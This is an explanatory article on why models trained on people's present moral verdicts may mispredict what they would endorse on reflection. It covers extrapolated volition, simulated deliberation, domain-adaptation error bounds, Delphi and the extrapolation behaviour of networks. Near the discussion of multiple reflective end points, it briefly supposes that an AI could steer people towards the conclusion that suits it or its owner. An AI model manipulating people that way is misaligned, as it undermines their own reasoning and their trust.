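# Why models trained on today's judgments may mispredict what people would endorse on reflection

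## What the predictor is trained on and what it is asked to predict

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, or in ways they would approve of. This involves both choosing a goal and the technical work of getting a system to pursue it. Under one family of proposals for the goal, dating back to 2004, a powerful AI should act on what people would endorse after long and well-informed thought, and give less weight to what they endorse today. Nobody has done that thinking, so anyone who wants an AI to follow its results has to estimate them. The obvious tool is a model trained on judgments people have already made.

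Present endorsement is the verdict people give now, with the information, time and concepts they have. Reflective endorsement is the verdict they would give after long, well-informed reflection under good conditions. An endorsement predictor is a model trained on human approvals or moral verdicts to predict the verdict on a new case. Those approvals and verdicts are all present endorsements, because no other kind exists yet.

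### Why aim past present endorsement

The best-known case for the reflective target is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has done what Fred asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and the sense in which he wants box B his volition.

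Fred needs only one fact to correct his mistake about the diamond, but other mistakes go deeper. In another example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. In fact, Fred hates Steve and has made up this explanation, though he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he felt less hatred, he would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition. Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to everyone. It is what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together. The AI acts where those extrapolated wishes agree.

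Landgrebe, Barnes and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target—Attitudes on "near-term" AI*, add two considerations that concern society more than Fred. First, a very influential AI that serves present values could lock them in, including their moral failures. Second, if each group expects AI to serve the present values of whoever controls it, each has a reason to fight for control and neglect safety. Rivals might all accept a procedure for improving values instead. The paper's "silly example" is that believers of different denominations would happily let God settle their disputes, since each expects God to take their side.

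A more sceptical motive comes from philosophical arguments that use the evolutionary origins of our values to cast doubt on them. Dale and Saad (2024) examine what these arguments imply for alignment in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*. If the arguments succeed, what people endorse now seems a poor thing for a model to copy. But what they would endorse on reflection may be open to the same doubt, since people reflect with the values they have.

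The standing objection to extrapolating people's wishes is paternalism, and Yudkowsky accepts much of it. He writes that people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because humans are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it. He thinks this rule fails for a machine with a genie's powers, because obeying a disastrous wish is then no better than murder. His reply shows why literal obedience is dangerous, but not that anybody can extrapolate well.

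### Whether people say they want it

In the first survey in *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022) asked roughly 1,000 people in the United States about eight contested moral questions, then about seven mechanisms for settling such questions: democracy, world-class experts, maximizing happiness, maximizing consent, the agreement of friends and family, thinking for a very long time, and debate between well-intentioned experts. The sample was recruited online and was not nationally representative. Respondents were divided on the moral questions, as one would expect. For example, about 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral and about 45% strongly disagreed. They disagreed much less about the mechanisms, and on average agreed that each of the seven would lead to good social policy.

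Agreement rose when the researchers then described a future society of well-meaning people, all far cleverer and better educated than anyone today. It fell when they told respondents to suppose that this society reached the opposite of the respondents' own view on abortion, but it stayed positive on average for every mechanism except friends and family.

Support for the mechanisms may partly reflect respondents' expectation that reflection would prove them right. Most expected the mechanisms to move opinion towards their own current view, and over 80% thought it unlikely that they would change their minds on a moral belief in the next ten years. Expecting to be proved right can't be the whole explanation, because its correlation with support was below 0.5 for every mechanism. A follow-up by Hobbhahn and Landgrebe in October 2022 found that rewording the questions made little difference, while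 reminding people that the decision-makers had flaws, or different politics, lowered support. The largest worry for AI is that agreement was much lower when the researchers replaced the benevolent humans in the description of the ideal future society with benevolent AIs.

The third survey asked about AI directly. Landgrebe and colleagues described to 1,000 US participants three AI systems much smarter than any human: a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot employee. They then offered five ways of choosing the systems' instructions. Participants most favoured having the AI consider many possible outcomes and take the action it believes best for society. Asking a wide range of people what they prefer and doing what the users would do "if they had a very long time to think about it" came next, roughly level. Following the users' own values ranked fourth, and was popular for the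 assistant but much less so for the government adviser. Doing whatever the company wants came last.

The researchers read this as support for "reflection procedures", which is a little generous, because only the option about thinking for a very long time describes reflective endorsement, and it did no better than an ordinary opinion poll. The winning option lets the AI judge what is good for society, which seems inconsistent with the distrust of AI decision-makers in the earlier survey. *Aligned with who?*, a forum post that summarizes all three surveys, notes this and suggests that the difference may come from the earlier scenario, in which AIs made every decision, or may just be noise. Another possibility is that every option in the third survey included an AI, so respondents couldn't choose a human instead.

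### A verdict nobody has reached

Even if the target is right, nobody can look it up because, as Yudkowsky puts it, people don't have a little display in the back of the neck that shows their volition. Somebody must build a procedure, which he calls a "dynamic", that takes in knowledge about a person and produces the extrapolated wish. But calling a procedure's output a person's volition doesn't make it so. For example, someone could imagine Fred replaced by a potted plant, decode the waving of the leaves, and call the result Fred's volition.

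Extrapolation is easy in the diamond example because the Fred who knows about box B is almost exactly today's Fred. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want the code of a friendly AI to be. To answer, Fred would need years of education and new skills, and he would have to consider moral questions that he can't yet put into words. Different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs.

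Yudkowsky has three words for what goes wrong here, which he describes as ad hoc:

- *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps to it were. At short distance the person readily agrees once someone explains. At medium distance they would need extended education and argument before it seemed obvious in retrospect. At long distance they find the wish blankly incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous.
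- *Spread* is unpredictability. Fred may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody knows or can compute.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Given a banana, Fred wouldn't want it; denied one, he would complain.

Each of these also makes things harder for a model that learns from verdicts. When the distance is large, the verdicts it is trained on differ greatly from the one it should output. When the spread is large, there may be no single reflective verdict to predict, only a range of verdicts that depend on which arguments a person happened to hear first. When people are muddled, the labels they provide are muddled too.

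In Yudkowsky's design, the young AI "does not guess" when spread and muddle grow too high. It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down. Distance and spread also weaken positive instructions ("do this") much faster than prohibitions ("don't do that"). If our future selves, extrapolated unimaginably far, have an 80% chance of treasuring cheesecake for reasons we can't follow today, that is a decent reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes but a bad reason to fill their lives with them. An ordinary endorsement predictor has no such safeguards unless its designers add them. It returns a verdict on any case in the right format, even when the extrapolation is hopeless.

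Extrapolated volition never became an engineering plan. According to *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Yudkowsky apparently considered it obsolete almost as soon as it was published, but no replacement has been widely accepted.

### Leike's plan for a learned version

The clearest plan for teaching something like it to a language model is *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023) by Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI. He modeled it on the mini-public, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study a policy question, argue about it and reach a decision. A reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months, but a widely used AI system faces millions of questions that depend on values, such as whether to refuse a certain joke or what to tell someone who asks about abortion. Leike proposed recording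 some real deliberations and having a language model imitate deliberations on the other questions, in four steps.

1. Collect value questions. Paid workers go through chatbot conversations and pick out the controversial ones and the grey areas of the company's content policy. They leave out purely intellectual tasks such as mathematics.
2. Record people deliberating. Participants from varied backgrounds study a question with the help of an AI assistant, which writes them a neutral briefing. They discuss it, look for a compromise and explain their decisions. Each also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views.
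3. Train a language model on the records, so that when it is given one participant's background it produces what that participant would contribute.
4. Simulate. For a new question, copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate, and some rule combines their conclusions. It could be discussion until they compromise, a ranked vote, or quadratic voting, which lets a minority that cares strongly about an issue put more weight on it.

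Leike imagined a button beside each ChatGPT answer that would let a user object and start a simulated mini-public within minutes. He estimated that a dollar would buy dozens of hours of deliberation at 2023 prices. He wanted humans involved in every important decision and did not mean to replace real democratic decisions.

Leike considered three ways to measure how good the simulation is. The usual training score mostly measures whether the model chooses the right words, which hardly matters here. Participants could rate how well the model represents them. The best check, but also the most expensive, is to compare the simulated decision with that of a real mini-public on the same question. He wanted such comparisons to be made continually to keep the model from going wrong, and he warned that it might do badly on rare opinions and on questions outside the range of its training.

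Leike's plan only partly captures what people would endorse on reflection. People who have studied and argued about a question give a more considered verdict than people who glance at it, but their verdict still reflects only a short deliberation by people today. Leike notes that extrapolated volition would need simulated people who revise their views over time, while his proposal represents humanity's current values. When people change their minds, the developers record new deliberations and train the model again. Moral progress under the plan is therefore no faster than human moral progress, which Leike lists as a drawback.

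He also considered future value questions, which may demand more expertise than ordinary participants have. Ideally, the simulated participants would then be cleverer than the real ones. This exposes the plan to the subject's central difficulty, because people's values tend to shift as they learn more and think more critically. If a much cleverer simulated participant rejects something the real one believes, that might be what the real person would come to think, or it might be an error in the model. Comparing the simulation with a real mini-public can't show which, because no mini-public has had the extra education being simulated.

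Other objections concern the use of such a system more than its accuracy. Leike himself lists the objection that no one can be blamed when a simulated decision goes wrong, and *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that language models cannot serve some democratic functions even in principle. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* discusses a related approach, which keeps the real participants and uses AI as a mediator to help them find common ground. Work on simulated deliberation also continues, and *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) examines its problems of representation and interaction.

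### Training data, labels and the cases outside them

Suppose a company wants a model to judge white lies. It collects ten thousand short stories in which someone tells a small lie to spare another person's feelings, for example about a haircut or a disappointing present. A person, called a labeller, thinks about each story for half a minute and judges the lie "acceptable" or "wrong". This verdict is the story's label. The stories and their labels are the training data. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels.

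The company wants verdicts on new stories, since it already has verdicts on those ten thousand. If the model correctly predicts the verdict on a story about a burnt dinner, although no dinner appeared in training, it has generalized. Developers usually test this by holding back some labelled stories and checking the model's answers on them. The test is fair for stories of the same sort. It also compares the model's answers with what people endorse now, because the same kind of labeller supplied the correct answers.

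A woman with dementia asks her carer every morning where her husband is. He died years ago, but the carer says he is at work. This story is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the cases in the training data in a way that matters to the answer. A haircut story set in a lighthouse would also be unusual, but the setting wouldn't affect the answer. In the training stories, the listener could remember the lie, and might find it out and resent it. The model may have learned that kind lies about small things are acceptable, or that lies are acceptable when the listener would forgive them later. Both rules fit all ten thousand labels, but they may give different answers about the dead husband, and the data doesn't show which rule the labellers were following.

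So a model can match its labels perfectly and still mispredict what people would endorse on reflection, in three ways. First, it may be applied to situations that the data never contained, like the carer's. Second, someone who reasons further than any labeller did may change the verdict on a familiar case. After years of thought, they might decide that even the kind remark about the haircut deprives a friend of something. Third, the concepts may change. If people came to think that "lie" had lumped together two different acts, the old labels might lack the information needed to judge either one.

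## How the error divides into parts, and which part more data cannot reduce

Predicting reflective verdicts from present ones is a case of domain adaptation, a problem that machine learning researchers have studied for about twenty years. A model learns from labelled examples in one setting, the source, and then makes predictions in another, the target, where labels are scarce or missing. Each setting has a mix of cases (how often each sort of case comes up) and a labelling function (the rule that gives the correct verdict on each case). For an endorsement predictor, the source is the training stories with present verdicts, and the target is the cases the AI later handles, with reflective verdicts.

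The mix of cases and the verdicts can change separately. In an input shift, known in machine learning as covariate shift, different cases come up but the right verdict on each stays the same. In a labelling gap, known as concept shift, the present verdict on a case differs from the reflective one. The name "concept shift" is misleading here because no concept has to change. Someone who decides after years of thought that the remark about the haircut was wrong can still mean the same thing by "lie" as the labeller did.

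### A bound with three parts

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved an upper limit on a model's error in the target setting. Put in terms of endorsements, it reads:

> error on reflective verdicts ≤ error on present verdicts + distance between the two sets of cases + labelling gap

The error on present verdicts is the share of cases like those in the training data on which the predictor differs from what people say now. The test on held-back stories measures this error.

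The distance measures how much the mix of cases differs between training and use. Any two rules the model could have learned may disagree on some cases, and the distance is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules, between how often such cases occur in training and how often they occur in use. For example, the small-lies rule and the forgiveness rule agree on all ten thousand white-lie stories. If they disagree on every story about dementia, and the AI works only with dementia patients, the distance reaches its maximum of 1. Developers can estimate the distance from the cases without any verdicts. But the rules they compare have to include the two labelling functions, or the distance can miss the difference that matters. If the only rules are "approve everything" and "condemn everything", they disagree on every case in both settings, so the distance is zero however little the settings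 have in common.

The labelling gap is how often the present and reflective verdicts differ on the same case. Researchers could average it over the training cases or over the cases the AI meets in use, and the bound takes the smaller average. There are two ways to derive the bound. The first starts with the cases met in use, where the predictor can only be wrong about the reflective verdict if the predictor differs from the present verdict or the present verdict differs from the reflective one. The second makes the same split on the training cases. In both, the distance between the two sets of cases limits how much an error rate can change from one set to the other. Each derivation gives a valid upper limit on the error, so the smaller limit is valid too.

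A small labelling gap is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose reflection would confirm every verdict on the training stories but reverse every verdict about dementia patients. The gap averaged over the training stories is zero, so it adds nothing to the bound, yet a predictor used in a care home could be wrong every time. The inequality still holds, but only because the distance is now 1, and no predictor can be wrong more than 100% of the time. Whenever present and reflective verdicts agree only on the training cases, the distance term alone has to account for the error caused by their disagreement elsewhere.

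More data reduces some parts of the error. Zhao and colleagues also give a version of the bound for finite samples, with extra terms for the error that comes from seeing only some of the cases. One of those terms is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many examples halve it. More labels of the same kind also help the model fit present verdicts, and a wider range of stories brings the training cases closer to the cases in use. But more data cannot reduce the labelling gap, because it is a difference between human verdicts and doesn't depend on the model or the size of the training set.

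### The same cases with different verdicts

The arithmetic is easiest when the two sets of cases are identical, so that the distance is zero. In an example with 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the predictor gets the present verdict wrong on 40 (4%), and reflection would overturn the present verdict on 100 (10%). Both figures are invented, though researchers have measured how often verdicts change in some settings.

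How often the predictor is wrong about the reflective verdict depends on how far the 40 and the 100 overlap. If the predictor gets a present verdict wrong and reflection would overturn that verdict, the two differences cancel, because with only two possible verdicts the predictor must have given the reflective one by accident.

| Misses that fall on overturned cases | Wrong about the reflective verdict |
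|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 140 cases (14%) |
| 4 of 40 (what chance would give) | 132 cases (13.2%) |
| 20 of 40 | 100 cases (10%) |
| 40 of 40 | 60 cases (6%) |

So the error lies between 6% and 14%. If the company then collects enough labels for the predictor to match present verdicts perfectly, its error on reflective verdicts becomes 10%, because it copies all 100 verdicts that reflection would overturn and makes no other mistakes. The extra labels reduce the error if it started at 14% but increase it if it started at 6%. The error stays the same if half of the original misses fell on overturned cases.

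A model's misses could plausibly cluster on labels that people would take back on reflection. When a tired labeller presses the wrong button, a model that has learned the general pattern will miss that label, and the labeller would also take it back on reflection. But the usual test score counts this miss and an ordinary mistake alike, so nobody could tell them apart from the score, and removing either looks like progress.

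Zhao and colleagues construct an extreme case in which source and target cases look identical to the model but carry opposite labels. Every rule is wrong about each case in exactly one of the two settings, so its two error rates add up to 100%, and lowering the source error raises the target error by the same amount. They saw a milder version when they trained models to recognize handwritten digits and house numbers, using a method that makes source and target images look alike to the model. Accuracy on the target images rose quickly in fewer than ten rounds and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source images kept improving. The decline came from differences in how common each digit was, since the correct label for a given image was the same in both settings.

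### Why the labels cannot pick out the target

Even a very clever learner could not work out from present labels what people would endorse on reflection. This is an identification problem, meaning that the labels would look the same whichever answer were true.

Imagine two worlds in which people give the same verdicts today on the same ten thousand stories. Long reflection would leave all of those verdicts unchanged in both worlds, but it would lead people to accept the carer's lie about the dead husband in one world and condemn it in the other. A training procedure that uses today's verdicts as labels receives the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same predictor, which must be wrong about the lie in one of them. If the reflective verdicts in the two worlds differ on 20% of cases, a yes-or-no predictor's error rates in the two worlds add up to at least 20%, so its error rate is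 at least 10% in one of them. Another million labels of the same kind would not change this. We also can't tell from the labels whether reflection would overturn some of them, since they record today's verdict either way.

The model still gives an answer about the carer. That answer comes from its inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that determine which of the many rules fitting the data training selects. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes how a training procedure could return many predictors that score about equally well but behave differently on unfamiliar data, and how the procedure doesn't distinguish the good ones from the rest. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) adds that this follows from the training objective, which measures error only on cases like those in training. A model's biases may happen to produce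 the answers people would reach on reflection, but its fit to the labels is no evidence that they do.

Showing the model the new cases without verdicts would not, in general, solve the problem, as Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. They studied models that may list several labels when unsure, and required the list to include the true label at a set rate, such as 90% of the time, for every kind of label. Their proof uses two possible targets that have the same labelled training data and the same unlabelled new cases, even in unlimited supply, and differ only in their hidden labels. A model without target labels must treat both targets alike, so to be reliable on both it has to give needlessly long lists on one of them. For the carer, this would mean answering "acceptable or wrong" where one verdict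 would have been enough. The result does not apply if researchers can assume some link between the two settings, for instance that only the mix of cases has changed, but for reflective verdicts that would mean assuming there is no labelling gap.

Labels from the target do help, and surprisingly few would make a start. With two possible verdicts, 90% reliability and 95% confidence, Han and colleagues' formula requires at least 42 labelled target cases of each verdict. With fewer, their procedure has to list that verdict for every case. A company with ten thousand present verdicts could easily collect 84 more labels, but these would have to be reflective verdicts, and nobody has any.

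Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make a related argument about attempts to find what people really value by subtracting their mistakes. They describe a person as having a reward function, which scores actions by how much the person wants them, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. If Fred plans to kill Steve, for example, he may value justice and reason badly about it, value Steve's death and reason well, or be perfectly irrational and want the opposite of everything he does.

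Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, fails here. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as "he wants to do exactly what he does". And reversing both the wants and the planner in any sensible account of a person gives another account of about the same complexity. This part of the argument is not fully formal, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it. They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake, and that it cannot get these from observation alone. They do not think the problem is hopeless, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational and so must share some of these assumptions.

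The theorem doesn't quite apply to reflective endorsement, because giving a reflective verdict is itself behaviour, and a complete description of how someone would behave in every situation would include it. But deciding which conditions are good for thinking again requires a normative assumption, which present labels don't contain.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The labels don't settle the matter, so a developer has to assume something about how source and target are related. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) tested three natural assumptions: that the two sets of cases are similar, that some single rule does well on both, and that the right verdict on each case is the same in both settings. They found that if either of the first two is missing, the remaining two do not guarantee success. In *A Survey on Domain Adaptation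 Theory*, Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) describe the worst case. For any learning method, and any number of source labels and unlabelled target cases, some labelling function exists for which the method has at least an even chance of being wrong on half the target cases or more, which is no better than random guessing.

A model can fail on new cases even if no verdict changes, as an example in the survey shows. The possible cases are numbered along a line. The model is trained on the odd-numbered cases, which are all acceptable, and then used on the even-numbered ones, which are all wrong. No case changes its verdict, because no case appears in both sets. But a model that can only draw a cut-off somewhere along the line finds the two sets almost indistinguishable, so the rule that fits the training data perfectly fails on nearly every case in use. Moral verdicts don't normally alternate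 like this, and these theorems describe only worst cases. They do show that expecting a model to generalize requires a further assumption, that similar cases deserve similar verdicts.

A common repair for input shift is reweighting, which gives more weight to training cases that resemble the cases the model meets in use. Ben-David and colleagues showed that reweighting can help on one task and harm on another, even when the training data are the same. Suppose stories about white lies are spread evenly from 0 to 1 by how much is at stake. Labellers accept the lies up to 0.7, condemn those from 0.7 to 0.9, and accept the rest, perhaps because at the highest stakes the truth would be cruel. If the model can only learn a single cut-off, with lies acceptable below it, its best choice is 0.7, which gets the top tenth of the stories wrong. If it then meets only stories from that top tenth, it is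 always wrong. Reweighting towards those stories moves the cut-off to 1, which makes it always right. But if people would reverse their verdicts on the top tenth after reflection, the original cut-off was right about every story, and the reweighted model is wrong about every story it meets. A developer who has only today's labels can't tell whether reflection would reverse those verdicts.

Another theorem in the survey shows how much other data a learner may need when it has no target labels. It assumes conditions that otherwise make learning easy: the two sets of cases are alike by the usual measure, no verdict changes between settings, and the learner knows that the target verdicts are either all "yes" or all "no". One target label would show which. Without one, the number of source labels and unlabelled target cases that the learner needs in the worst case grows with the square root of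 the number of possible cases. With a trillion possible stories, and the chance of failure and the permitted error adding up to 10%, that comes to almost 900,000 examples.

The same theory also shows that if the source and target cases are similar and some single rule does well on both sets of verdicts, even the simplest method of learning from the source will work. An endorsement predictor would meet these conditions if it stayed close to familiar cases and reflection overturned little. Developers can check the first condition by looking at the cases. Redko and colleagues note that checking the second, whether a common rule exists, usually takes at least some labels from the target.

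### A bound that covers both kinds of shift

Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, found a further fault in the bound by Zhao and colleagues. The bound compares the two labelling functions case by case, but training data define the source function only on cases that occur in the source. The function could take any value on other cases, so the average difference over the new cases may have no definite value. Researchers can partly fix this for present endorsement by asking people today about dementia, but they can't collect reflective verdicts in the same way.

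Chen and Xia's solution is to pair the new cases with training cases so that the total distance between partners is nearly as small as possible, then measure how much the labels differ within the pairs. The resulting limit on target error is again a sum of three parts: the source error, the distance between the cases, and the difference between paired labels. Two multipliers account for how sharply the model's output and the penalty for a mistake can change. Unlike the earlier bound, this one allows more than two verdicts and lets the same case receive different labels on different occasions. When a new case has no close neighbour, part of the measured label difference comes from the difference between the cases themselves. For example, if the nearest training story to the carer's is about a haircut, part of the difference between their labels comes from comparing a story about dementia with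 one about a haircut.

They tested the bound on data from a competition to predict how well mutated enzymes withstand heat, with about 9,000 samples from 180 enzyme families. They trained a small neural network on the largest family and estimated the bound for each of the other 179. The bound closely followed the network's true error, but they needed laboratory results from all of those families to measure the label differences. Developers of an endorsement predictor would need some reflective verdicts before they could estimate the bound, so it can't replace those verdicts either.

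### When reflection has several end points

The reflective verdict, treated so far as unknown but definite, may depend on the order in which people meet arguments. This is one source of Yudkowsky's "spread". Two people could hear the same arguments, think equally hard and still disagree. One who first spends a year on the value of honesty may come to see the carer's excuse as a small betrayal, and every later argument about comfort as special pleading. One who starts with the patient's distress may conclude that honesty was never what mattered.

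Suppose that reflection overturns 80 of the 1,000 present verdicts whichever order the arguments come in, and another 40 only when the arguments for honesty come first. A perfect copy of present verdicts is then wrong on 12% of the cases for people who hear the honesty arguments first and on 8% for people who hear them later. If half of all people hear each order, the average is 10%, the same figure as before. But no single verdict on the 40 disputed cases can be right more than half the time, so even a predictor with complete information about human reflection would average 20 mistakes per 1,000 cases. Statisticians call this irreducible error, which remains even for the best possible predictor because the case alone does not determine the answer.

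That calculation relied on knowing how many people take each route. If nobody has reflected, and nothing about good reflection favours one order over the other, that number does not exist. The error of the perfect copy then has no single value. It is 8% or 12%, depending on which order is chosen.

Present verdicts may have the same trouble. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) criticizes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots on people's ratings. It argues that people often have no settled opinion before someone asks, and form one from whatever the question brings to mind. In that case a different wording might have produced a different label, and even the 4% in the example is less reliable than it looks. This supports the worry about quick ratings more than the worry about reflection, since years of thought might settle an opinion that thirty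 seconds could not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long account of deep learning theory, points out that preferences also vary with culture, expertise and context, and that a majority label can hide serious harm to a minority. If people's end points differ too, averaging them could also hide such harm.

One reply is that an AI may only need to give a verdict that some good process of reflection would reach, rather than the single correct one. By this standard, either answer is acceptable in the 40 disputed cases, so the perfect copy's error falls to a definite 8%, and nobody has to decide which argument should come first. People already accept something like this when they trust a thoughtful friend's judgment, knowing that another thoughtful friend might have judged differently.

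The reply needs a limit on which processes count as good. If they include every way a person might be talked into something, almost any verdict will qualify, and the standard will be as useless as a model that always answers "acceptable or wrong". The standard also can't treat each case separately. An AI that lies to one patient and insists on the truth with another just like them may be following an acceptable end point each time, but nobody might reach that combination. An AI that talks with people can also influence which arguments they hear first, so it could steer them towards the end point that suits it or its owner. Even if these problems are solved, the present labels are still wrong in the other 80 cases, whichever argument comes first.

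## Situations unlike any in the training data

The distance term in the error bound limits how much worse a model can do on cases unlike its training data, but developers can't use it to predict which mistakes the model will make. The model will return some verdict on the carer's lie about the dead husband, and researchers have studied what produces such verdicts.

### Delphi, an early model of moral verdicts

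Delphi, first released in 2021, is an early language model trained directly on moral verdicts. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe training it on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, most of them made by educated white Americans working online. A user types in a situation and gets a short verdict. Delphi labels killing a bear "wrong", killing a bear to save a child "okay", and killing a bear to please a child "wrong".

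On judgments held back from training, Delphi agreed with the human labellers 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples. The team also wrote 259 new situations by adding details to simple ones. When a detail shifted people's verdict, Delphi's verdict always shifted in the same direction, though it matched the size of the shift only 74.5% of the time. So Delphi had learned more than a list of cases. But training on a thousandth of the examples was enough to reach 86.9% accuracy, and using all of them added only about six points.

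Delphi did less well on unusual questions. Jiang and colleagues say it makes mistakes that people rarely make on questions like "performing genocide if it creates jobs," since a person can weigh the jobs against the deaths. Delphi also called it "normal" to eat with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka, where many people find this offensive.

In a larger test, the researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, most often with those about poor or homeless people. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, it disagreed with only 0.2%. The researchers suggest that Delphi had learned people's hopes for the world as well as their prejudices. But the original wording can also be read as a description of the world as it is, and in some places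 poor people don't have that right in practice.

The team then collected human verdicts on questions that Delphi's public demo had got wrong, including some about genocide for the greater good, and trained the model again. Its rate of disagreement on human rights fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. The team could make this repair because users had already found the mistakes and people could easily supply the missing verdicts.

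In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) object to the whole approach of averaging people's moral judgments. They compare it to a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was almost exactly right. Averaging works for an ox because it has one weight that anyone can check. But the average moral judgment often just reflects the majority view, and the paper points out that in some parts of Europe most people hold discriminatory views about Roma.

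The later version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), argues that even a model that passed every test could only be expected to mimic the population that supplied its labels, at the time they supplied them. It also argues that nobody knows what a representative sample of moral situations would look like. Pollsters can check a sample of voters against the electoral roll, but there is no list of all the situations that call for a moral judgment. Delphi's 92.8% therefore applies to situations like those in its own collection, and nobody can say what share of all moral situations those represent.

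Jiang and colleagues accept part of this. They took their method from the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in many people's moral judgments. Rawls later added that principles of justice should also correct those judgments, with each adjusted to fit the other. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium. Delphi predicts what people endorse now, and the researchers say it doesn't complete this process.

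### Drifting towards the average verdict

Delphi's "it is normal" looks like a default answer, and neural networks often fall back on one. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text, and tested them on inputs that were less and less like the training data, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. As the inputs became stranger, the outputs moved towards a constant that was close to the best guess a model could make without seeing the input. Many researchers had assumed that networks behave erratically on strange inputs and make confident mistakes.

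Each layer of a neural network multiplies the signal by learned weights and adds fixed numbers, called biases, which are the same for every input. Training fits the weights to patterns in familiar inputs. The researchers' explanation is that an unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers, until the biases largely determine the output. When they calculated what the biases would produce without a signal, the result was close to the best constant guess.

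If a model had to predict the same probability of approval for every case, its best guess would be the share of approvals in its training data. If labellers accepted 7,000 of 10,000 stories about white lies, the model's output on a very strange case will drift towards "70% likely to be acceptable", whatever the case is. A user who sees only the more likely verdict will read "acceptable" for every such case. But the 70% only reflects which stories the company happened to collect. If most of them had been about malicious lies, the output on the same case would drift towards "wrong".

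Designers can use this tendency to make a model cautious. Kang and colleagues trained some models to predict a score for each possible response: 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. On unfamiliar inputs, such a model drifts towards the response with the best average score in training. If 70% of the training stories were acceptable, always answering "acceptable" would score 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 on average, so the model would fall back on abstaining. If 85% were acceptable, the same answer would average 0.85 − 0.6 = 0.25, so the model would fall back on answering "acceptable". With these scores, a company whose labellers approved of more than 80% of the stories would get a model that falls back on approving unfamiliar ones.

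Kang and colleagues found exceptions to the pattern, including adversarial inputs, which people design to fool a model. They also assumed that the right label for each input stays the same, which rules out a labelling gap. Their networks were far smaller than today's language models.

The finding may also be hard to apply to moral cases. The researchers measured how strange new inputs were by how easily a simple model could tell them from the training data. A sketch of a dog looks very different from a photograph of one, but the story about the carer is an ordinary story of a small, kind lie, and it could use much the same words as the training stories. Its signal may not shrink at all, in which case the model would answer as confidently as it does about haircuts.

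### Surface features that accompany the real reason

If two patterns always appeared together in the training data, a model may have learned to rely on the wrong one, even when it answers confidently about a case that looks ordinary. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options. By coincidence, all of them are family doctors. An AI assistant that learned "prefers family doctors" would match every past choice, but it would steer the patient away from specialists who explain things just as well.

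Their test deliberately creates such coincidences and then removes them. In the first stage, a language model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices made by one user. In one set, the user chooses between AI tools for legal work. The preferred tool always avoids harming people and adapts to its user, while the rejected tool always corrects past errors and behaves the same way for everyone. The user may care about avoiding harm or may just like adaptable tools, and either would explain every choice.

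In the second stage, the researchers swap the surface features. One tool now avoids harm but doesn't adapt, and the other corrects past errors and does adapt. The model predicts which one the user will choose. Its score is the share of predictions that follow the value rather than the surface feature, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

The values came from two established lists: six moral duties described by the philosopher W. D. Ross and five social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The researchers used a language model to generate 38 pairs of opposite surface features, such as formal and informal address, and kept 20 that human raters found shallow, evenly matched and widely applicable. They placed the choices in eight fields, including healthcare, finance and law, and ended up with 12,000 questions for each model.

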